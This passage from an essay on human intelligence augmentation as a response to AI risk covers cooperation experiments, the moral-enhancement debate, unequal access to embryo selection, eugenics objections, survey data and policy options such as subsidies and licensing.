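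People with higher intelligence accomplish more, even at the highest levels anyone has studied, so a supporter of augmentation can reasonably expect enhanced people to accomplish a lot. But counting accomplishments such as patents doesn't show whether they make the world safer, since a patent on a weapon counts the same as a patent on a vaccine. Mark Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin both attended a programme for gifted children at Johns Hopkins University that grew out of the same research. Zuckerberg now runs Meta, and Brin has gone back to Google to work on AI.

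### Whether smarter people cooperate better

A slowdown needs rivals who can make an agreement and keep it. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos tested whether intelligence helps with this. They gave students at a British university a reasoning test and, without telling them why, put the higher and lower scorers into separate groups. On another day the students played a game in pairs for money. Each player won 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater won 50 and the partner won 12.

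After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing again. Cheating gained a player 2 points immediately, but if the partner then stopped cooperating, the cheater lost 23 points in every later round, for an average total of 69. Both groups began by cooperating about equally often. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%. The low scorers were more likely to cheat just after both players had cooperated, as if they had lost track of their own plan.

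When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low among both the clever students and the others, and most of the gap between them disappeared. The groups also differed little in games that offered no quick reward for cheating. The clever students were better at sticking to a profitable arrangement, but they were no kinder than the others.

That is encouraging for a treaty on AI, because racing also offers a quick gain followed by a long-term loss. But higher intelligence helps only if the players expect to meet again. A government that believed the first AGI would settle everything would be in something like the last round, where extra intelligence did little for cooperation.

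Enhanced people would also have to deal with everyone else. *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) found that groups of mixed ability cooperated more overall than groups separated by ability. The less able players did better in mixed groups and the more able did worse, so clever people might prefer to keep to themselves. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation fell because the more able players had less trust in the less able. People with enhanced genomes would presumably know they were enhanced, and the people they negotiated with might know too. The gaps in ability in these experiments were ordinary, so the results are only weak evidence of what a gap of 50 or 100 IQ points would do.

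### Making people better as well as cleverer

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement is dangerous unless people also become more moral. In their view, scientific progress keeps making it easier for a few people to kill millions, and smarter people would speed up that progress. They therefore wanted research into moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that make people more altruistic and fair.

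As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a million people have the means to destroy civilisation, and that each has a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is about 1%, which adds up to about 63% over a century. If enhancement gave ten times as many people the means, the yearly risk would be nearly 10%. If moral enhancement also made everyone half as likely to do so, the risk would still be about 5%. It would have to make them a tenth as likely just to keep the risk at 1%.

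Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, disputed the assumption that harming is easier than helping. In 2009 a passenger who tackled a bomber on a flight to Detroit probably saved 290 people in moments, and vaccines have saved hundreds of millions. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, had a good answer. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few ever get the chance to save as many people. Staying alive depends on many conditions holding at once, and disrupting just one can be enough to kill someone.

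Harris was more convincing about the causes of disaster. Carelessness and stupidity can kill as many people as malice, and enhancement might reduce both. Enhanced scientists might also deal with new diseases and asteroids, and each year of delay means deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Although Persson and Savulescu include AI in their list of dangerous technologies, Harris's argument fits AI better than theirs does. Hardly anyone building AGI wants to kill people, and the danger comes mainly from mistakes and competition.

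Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never asked for cognitive enhancement to stop. They want both cognitive and moral enhancement, partly because finding a moral enhancement will take a lot of science. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, agree that holding back cognitive enhancement would endanger moral enhancement. According to *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), the two aims are hard to separate because improving someone's thinking properly involves aiming at some moral goods.

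Harris thinks education is the only moral enhancement with a record of success, and credits it with much of the decline in racism. Persson and Savulescu answer that people often know what is right and fail to do it. They cite twin studies suggesting that altruism is partly genetic, in which case parents could in principle select for it. But they admit that usable methods are a long way off and may come too late. Researchers would also need a measure of kindness to build a polygenic score for it, and people can easily give flattering answers on a questionnaire.

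Harris also objected that people who cannot choose to do wrong are not free, and so deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu replied that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and nobody thinks those people are unfree. By 2016 the argument had moved on to a distinction, described in *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016), between making people behave better and making them more motivated to be moral. The difference could be large with AI, because many people work on AGI in the belief that it will cure diseases and end poverty. If they are wrong about the risk, a stronger wish to help others would only make them work harder on AGI.

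## Who would get enhancement and what it would do to everyone else

Enhanced people would change life for everyone else even if none of them worked on AI. Rich parents might buy an advantage that poor parents can't afford, and people who don't want enhancement might have to accept it or lose their jobs. Genetic advantages would pass to grandchildren, some countries might get them decades before others, and a small enhanced group might end up in charge. A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. For example, a subsidy would help people who can't pay for enhancement but increase the pressure on people who don't want it.

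### Whether one person's gain is another's loss

A positional good is worth having only because other people lack it. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) argue in *Cognitive Enhancement* that most mental abilities are also valuable for other reasons. A good memory is useful even if everyone has one, and people who solve a shared problem help others who had no part in solving it. If intelligence were purely positional, they argue, enhancing it would waste time and money, because everyone would spend both and no one would get ahead.

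These benefits to others can be very large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If enhanced people solved alignment, people without enhancement would get nearly all the benefit, but they would also suffer nearly all the harm if enhanced people built a dangerous AI.

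Parents may have more competitive aims. *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer, Tan and colleagues, 2023) asked Americans whether they would choose among their embryos to raise a child's chance of attending one of the country's top 100 colleges from 3% to 5%. If the service were free and safe and they were already having IVF, 38% thought they would probably use it. One child's place at such a college comes almost entirely at another's expense, because the colleges would still admit about 3% of students if every family did the same.

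Competition also puts pressure on people who would rather not use enhancement. Bostrom and Sandberg mention a suggestion that many people would prefer airlines and hospitals whose staff took drugs to stay alert, which could eventually make the drugs a condition of employment. They compare this to literacy. Modern societies force children to learn to read and heavily penalise adults who can't, and hardly anyone objects. The comparison is fair for a cheap, safe method, but reading has no side effects and adults can still learn it, while embryo selection can't enhance anyone already born.

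In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even enhanced people could lose out. If the technology keeps improving, each group of enhanced children will soon have to compete with younger people who have better enhancements. He calls this an "enhanced rat race" and says it depends partly on whether people can update their enhancements. People can switch drugs, but genetic enhancement at conception is permanent. A child born with a 20-point gain could face competitors with 40-point gains before finishing university.

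### Who can get it now

Stimulants are cheap, so access depends mostly on finding a doctor who will prescribe them. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that this favours people with good connections and information. But drugs might also narrow the gap between more and less able people. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a 2005 study by Delia Randall and colleagues, who pooled results from 89 students. Modafinil improved sustained attention in the students with lower IQs, who averaged about 106, but not in those who averaged about 116. One small study isn't conclusive, but the result is consistent with the knapsack experiment, in which people who did well without drugs tended to gain least from them.

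Nobody can buy a brain implant for enhancement, and the history of cochlear implants suggests that approval would not quickly bring wide access. Regulators approved cochlear implants for adults in the 1980s, but by common estimates fewer than one in ten American adults who could benefit have one.

Embryo screening is already on sale, at prices up to $50,000 plus the cost of IVF. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts traits including intelligence. The company says it can find a gap of 14 IQ points between a couple's embryos, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026). If a score explains 12% of the variation in IQ, the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of 20 embryos is about 14 points.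 The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo rather than one at random is half that, about 7 points, and most couples would gain less because few have 20 embryos.

Ancestry is a barrier as well as money. In 2018, about 79% of the people in large genetic studies had European ancestry, compared with about 16% of the world's population. Many genetic variants predict a trait only because they are usually inherited with a nearby variant that affects it, and the two may not occur together in other populations. In 2019 Alicia Martin and colleagues compared how well genetic scores predicted 17 traits, such as height and blood measurements, in people of different ancestries in Britain. The last column below applies their average results to choosing among ten embryos, assuming that genetic scores for IQ lose accuracy at the same rate.

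| Ancestry | Variation explained, compared with Europeans | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| European | 100% | 5.7 |
| South Asian | 63% | 4.5 |
| East Asian | 50% | 4.0 |
| African | 22% | 2.7 |

Scores for education may lose even more accuracy. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues built a score that explained 11 to 13% of the variation in schooling among Americans of European descent but only 1.6% among African Americans. The drop is in the score's accuracy and is not a measure of anyone's ability. Larger studies of other populations could correct much of it, but until then even a free service would give some families less than half the benefit others got.

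### Children, grandchildren and other countries

A genetic advantage, unlike tutoring, passes to the next generation without further payment. Meyer and colleagues warn that gains could build up in some families as wealth does. People with university degrees put their chance of using the service at 48%, compared with 40% for everyone else, even though both groups were told to assume it was free.

How much the gains build up over generations depends on whom the children marry. Suppose selection adds 5 IQ points in each generation of a family. A child inherits, on average, half of each parent's genetic advantage, so someone who marries outside the selecting families passes on only half of their own advantage.

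| Generation | Gain if everyone marries within the group | Gain if everyone marries outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 9.4 |

If enhanced people marry outside their group, the gain never exceeds 10 points. Educated people tend to marry one another, so the likely result lies between the two columns. Even a 20-point gain would take about a century, and IVF patients usually gain less than 5 points per generation. Strong methods would create a larger gap in the first generation.

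The differences between countries could be even greater. About a third of the world's babies are born in Africa, where IVF is scarcest and the scores work worst. tsvibt worries in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that people who missed out might lose faith in their own future and in their ability to influence enhanced people. If they stopped caring what happened, public pressure to control dangerous AI would weaken.

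### Whether fairness requires enhancement or forbids it

In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), the philosophers Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler argued that equal opportunity may sometimes require changing people's genes as well as their schools. They also noted that how a society organises work determines who can take part. A person who can't read is severely disadvantaged in a modern city but would not have been in a Stone Age band. If enhanced people reorganised work to suit themselves, others could become disabled without any change in their abilities.

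Buchanan later became more optimistic. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) he compared biomedical enhancement to literacy and computers, which began with a few people and spread because they made everyone more productive. He expected governments to promote useful enhancements for the same reason. He and two colleagues wanted an international institute to step in where enhancements spread too slowly. It could offer prizes for wider access and, as a last resort, license a technology against its owner's wishes.

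Phones and vaccines support Buchanan's prediction better than IVF does. Nearly fifty years after the first IVF birth, only about one American baby in 40 is conceived that way. IVF requires a clinic, hormone injections and egg collection. A pill for intelligence might spread as quickly as phones did, but genetic methods would probably spread slowly unless lab-grown eggs made the process much easier.

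Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on everyone sharing the same human nature, and that biotechnology could change this. He feared that if some people were born clearly superior, they might claim superior rights. However, people already differ widely in intelligence, and democracies don't give more intelligent people extra votes. Fukuyama's fear is more plausible for tsvibt's target of 7 SD above the mean, because nobody has lived alongside such people.

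Michael Sandel argues in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) that people who see their talents as luck have a reason to share what they earn with those who were less lucky. If parents chose their children's talents, he thinks, successful people would feel less obligation to others, and people might blame parents who had declined to choose. This objection applies even if the gains are small. Bostrom and Sandberg answer related worries about parental love by pointing out that critics expected IVF to damage families and it did not. The IVF example is reassuring about parents, but it doesn't answer Sandel's point about solidarity between strangers.

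Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He applied this to genes for intelligence, even if selecting for them increased inequality. Later, he and Bostrom argued in *Human Enhancement Ethics* that people should judge each enhancement separately, asking who has access, who decides and what harm it does to others.

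Disability advocates object to the message selection sends. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch argued that prenatal testing lets one trait stand for a whole person, so parents reject a child they know almost nothing else about. Bostrom and Sandberg reply that this applies equally to existing tests for genetic disease, but Asch criticised those tests too, so the reply only answers people who accept them. If selection made learning disabilities rarer, people who had them might also find less support and fewer schools able to teach them.

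### Trusted researchers or everyone

The danger from AI gives supporters a reason besides price to restrict enhancement. On the earlier guess that one in 11,000 people with IQs above 145 works on AI risk, offering strong augmentation to 11,000 people at random would produce about one enhanced person working on AI risk, while offering it to 11,000 trusted safety researchers, if that many existed, would produce 11,000. Restricting it to those researchers would also avoid making AI developers smarter, at least until some of the researchers moved into AI development.

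But someone would have to choose who was enhanced, and whoever controlled the list would control a group far more able than its opponents. The method would also be hard to keep secret. tsvibt therefore assumes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that anyone may use enhancement. He thinks that restricting it would be largely infeasible and morally wrong, and that people shut out would have good reason to fight back. The genetic methods that raise intelligence also reduce disease, so society has a strong claim to them. He adds that the case for enhancement is stronger if it reduces the danger from AI even when access is open.

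Some evidence supports the claim that restriction is infeasible. British clinics may not choose embryos by predicted IQ, but The Guardian reported in December 2025 that patients were using data protection law to get their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight in America. An adult treatment that needed brain surgery would be much easier to restrict, because few hospitals could perform it.

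The moral argument has merit, but tsvibt expects equal access only in the medium term, after an early stage when enhancement is expensive. Children born in that early stage are the most likely to grow up before AGI arrives, and most of them would have rich parents willing to try something new and controversial. In the years that matter most, open access could therefore produce a small group that was neither chosen for trustworthiness nor representative of the public.

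A small enhanced group could also be dangerous, so open access is not simply a harder test. But tsvibt's hope that wide access would let the majority keep enhanced people in check is more realistic for a pill than for a genetic method used on embryos. If 40% of the world's parents used a strong genetic method from now on, only about a fifth of the population would be enhanced after 40 years, so the majority would have to restrain enhanced people without being enhanced themselves.

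Another reason tsvibt wants many people to be enhanced is so that some of them happen to be wise and persistent. An institution that enhanced adults could choose people who already have those traits, so restricting access makes the most sense for adults and the least for embryos. His assumption of open access is therefore reasonable for embryo enhancement, the method he prefers.

The power that enhanced people might gain looks less alarming than the power that advanced AI could give its owners. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that anyone who seizes a country has so far needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help, and that AI could replace them. Enhanced people would still need others' cooperation. They would also take twenty years to grow up, while a company can start a million copies of an AI as soon as it has the chips. But this comparison favours augmentation only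 if people use it instead of advanced AI. If the two arrived together, the owners of the AI might also be the first to be enhanced.

### The charge of eugenics

Eugenics was a movement to improve a population's inherited traits by controlling who had children. Conservatives, socialists and many scientists supported it, and it led to hundreds of thousands of forced or pressured sterilisations and eventually to mass murder in Nazi Germany. Intelligence was central to the movement. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. Officials had labelled many of them "feeble-minded", sometimes on the basis of early IQ tests.

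*There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’* (Ball, 2026) applies the word to a company that helps parents choose embryos, and Darnovsky (2021) warns of a "market-based eugenics". The usual defence is that nobody compels the parents. Darnovsky quotes the founder of the screening company Orchid: "no one's forcing you to buy our product." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction between "authoritarian" eugenics, in which states used force for supposed social benefits, and "liberal" eugenics, which relies on parents' free choice and a variety of values.

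A woman who chooses between her own embryos keeps the power to have children, which state sterilisation would take from her. But tsvibt rejects this defence of embryo selection as incomplete. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* he imagines a government that pays only light-skinned people to have children. The policy forces nobody and stops nobody from reproducing, yet it is plainly wrong.

He says the central mistake is the belief that society can decide which traits are good and should make sure children have them. He would leave the choice to parents, and *The principle of genomic liberty* would make that choice a right that protects them from state regulation. He also wants neutral genetic counselling, privacy, laws against genetic discrimination and no central control of the technology.

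This answer is in tension with tsvibt's own reason for wanting enhancement, which is to prevent human extinction. He warns against collective goals for reproduction "unless absolutely necessary", and observes that people have often used large benefits to society to justify overriding individuals. Preventing extinction would be as large a benefit as any, and intelligence, the trait he wants to increase, is the one eugenicists prized. He would still leave the choice to parents, but a frightened government that accepted his argument about AI might not.

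Social pressure can also narrow a choice that remains legal. Denmark has offered prenatal screening to all pregnant women since 2004, and more than 95% of those who learn that the fetus has Down's syndrome choose an abortion. Many would make the same choice without any pressure, but couples who decide differently are now unusual. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses companies such as Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Meyer and colleagues measured a mild form of social pressure. People who read that nine in ten prospective parents used embryo selection rated themselves 5 percentage points more likely to use it than people who read that one in ten did.

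### What people say they would accept

Americans are far more comfortable with embryo screening than with brain chips. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) found that 56% thought widespread use of chips for faster thinking would be bad for society, while 13% thought it would be good. Only 20% wanted one. Most people expected pressure to get a chip (60%) and a wider gap between rich and poor (57%). But 77% favoured implants that help paralysed people move, so Americans object mainly to enhancement. In a YouGov survey across 17 countries and territories, reported in *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024), 20% of people also said they would consider a brain chip, though the question was not limited to faster thinking.

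Harvard Medical School reported a 2023 survey of more than 1,400 Americans in which 72% approved of polygenic embryo screening in general, but only about a third approved of it for traits unrelated to disease. These opinions are not very firm, since approval was 28 percentage points lower when the researchers listed possible concerns at the start (Medical Xpress, 2024).

The newest study suggests that people care more about IQ than they admit. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked 735 Americans which tests they would want for their embryos, and 79% wanted one for heart disease and 65% one for low IQ. The researchers asked another 732 people to choose between two embryos after seeing their test results. According to the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos*, a raised risk of heart disease lowered an embryo's chance of being picked by 40 percentage points, and a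 raised chance of low IQ lowered it by 32 points. A sample of 623 people in China showed the same pattern.

If clinics routinely reported predicted IQ, many parents would therefore probably use the predictions, including some who would never have asked for them. But the choices in these surveys were hypothetical, and the predictions looked more reliable than real ones. Avoiding a low IQ is also different from seeking a high one, and none of the surveys asked about a gain of 50 points.

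Public opinion can also change quickly. Meyer and colleagues note that most Americans objected to IVF in 1969, but more than 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born.

### Subsidies, licences and limits

The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* argues that changing embryos' genes could bring new forms of inequality and discrimination, and the group supports keeping it banned. A ban avoids those dangers if every country enforces it. Otherwise, rich people will travel to countries where they can get it, and the ban will stop only those who can't afford to go.

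*Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2011) suggests that subsidising enhancement for the poor could be economically efficient, as subsidising education is. Present embryo screening probably would not raise enough extra tax to cover its cost. Suppose IVF and screening cost $40,000 per baby and raise IQ by a generous 5 points. On the earlier estimate that each point adds 2.1% to a man's income, a man who would have earned $50,000 a year earns $5,250 more. If the government takes a quarter of that in tax for 40 years, starting when he is 21, and discounts future money by 3% a year, the extra tax is worth about $17,000 at his birth. For a woman, at 3.6% per point, it is worth about $29,000. A strong method that cost $100,000 and added 42 points would pay for itself, but only if income kept rising with IQ at the same rate far beyond the range anyone has studied.

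Public provision would reach more people than a partial subsidy. Israel pays for IVF until a couple has two children, and about one Israeli baby in 20 is conceived through IVF, roughly twice the American share. But a government that pays has to decide which traits to pay for. Fukuyama thought a democracy could plausibly return to state eugenics in only one way, by raising the genetic prospects of the least able people in the name of equality.

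Bostrom and Sandberg also consider licensing risky enhancements to people who show that they understand them and can handle them responsibly. They admit that a demanding test might exclude the less able people who have most to gain. Licences would also do little to protect embryos, because the parents would take the test but the child would bear the risk. Bostrom and Sandberg also discuss allowing any enhancement that is no more dangerous than smoking or mountain climbing. That standard might suit adults, but few people would accept it for a baby.

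Limits on employers protect people who decline enhancement. Pew Research Center notes that some American states already forbid employers to require implants. A 2008 federal law also bars most employers from asking for genetic information. Such laws would matter more if strong enhancement methods worked, because a saliva sample would then be enough to identify an enhanced person. Nobody reaches a polygenic score 10 standard deviations above the mean by chance. But no law can easily stop employers from preferring whoever does the job best.

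Soldiers have less protection. The US Air Force gave pilots amphetamine for long missions and called it voluntary, but a commander could ground a pilot who refused. In 2002 two American pilots who had taken the drug bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan by mistake, killing four, and the pilots' lawyers partly blamed the drug. tsvibt worries that a government that forces people to accept enhancement might also force them to work on AGI. The employment rules in the American law on genetic information don't cover the armed forces, so the law would not stop them from looking for enhanced people.
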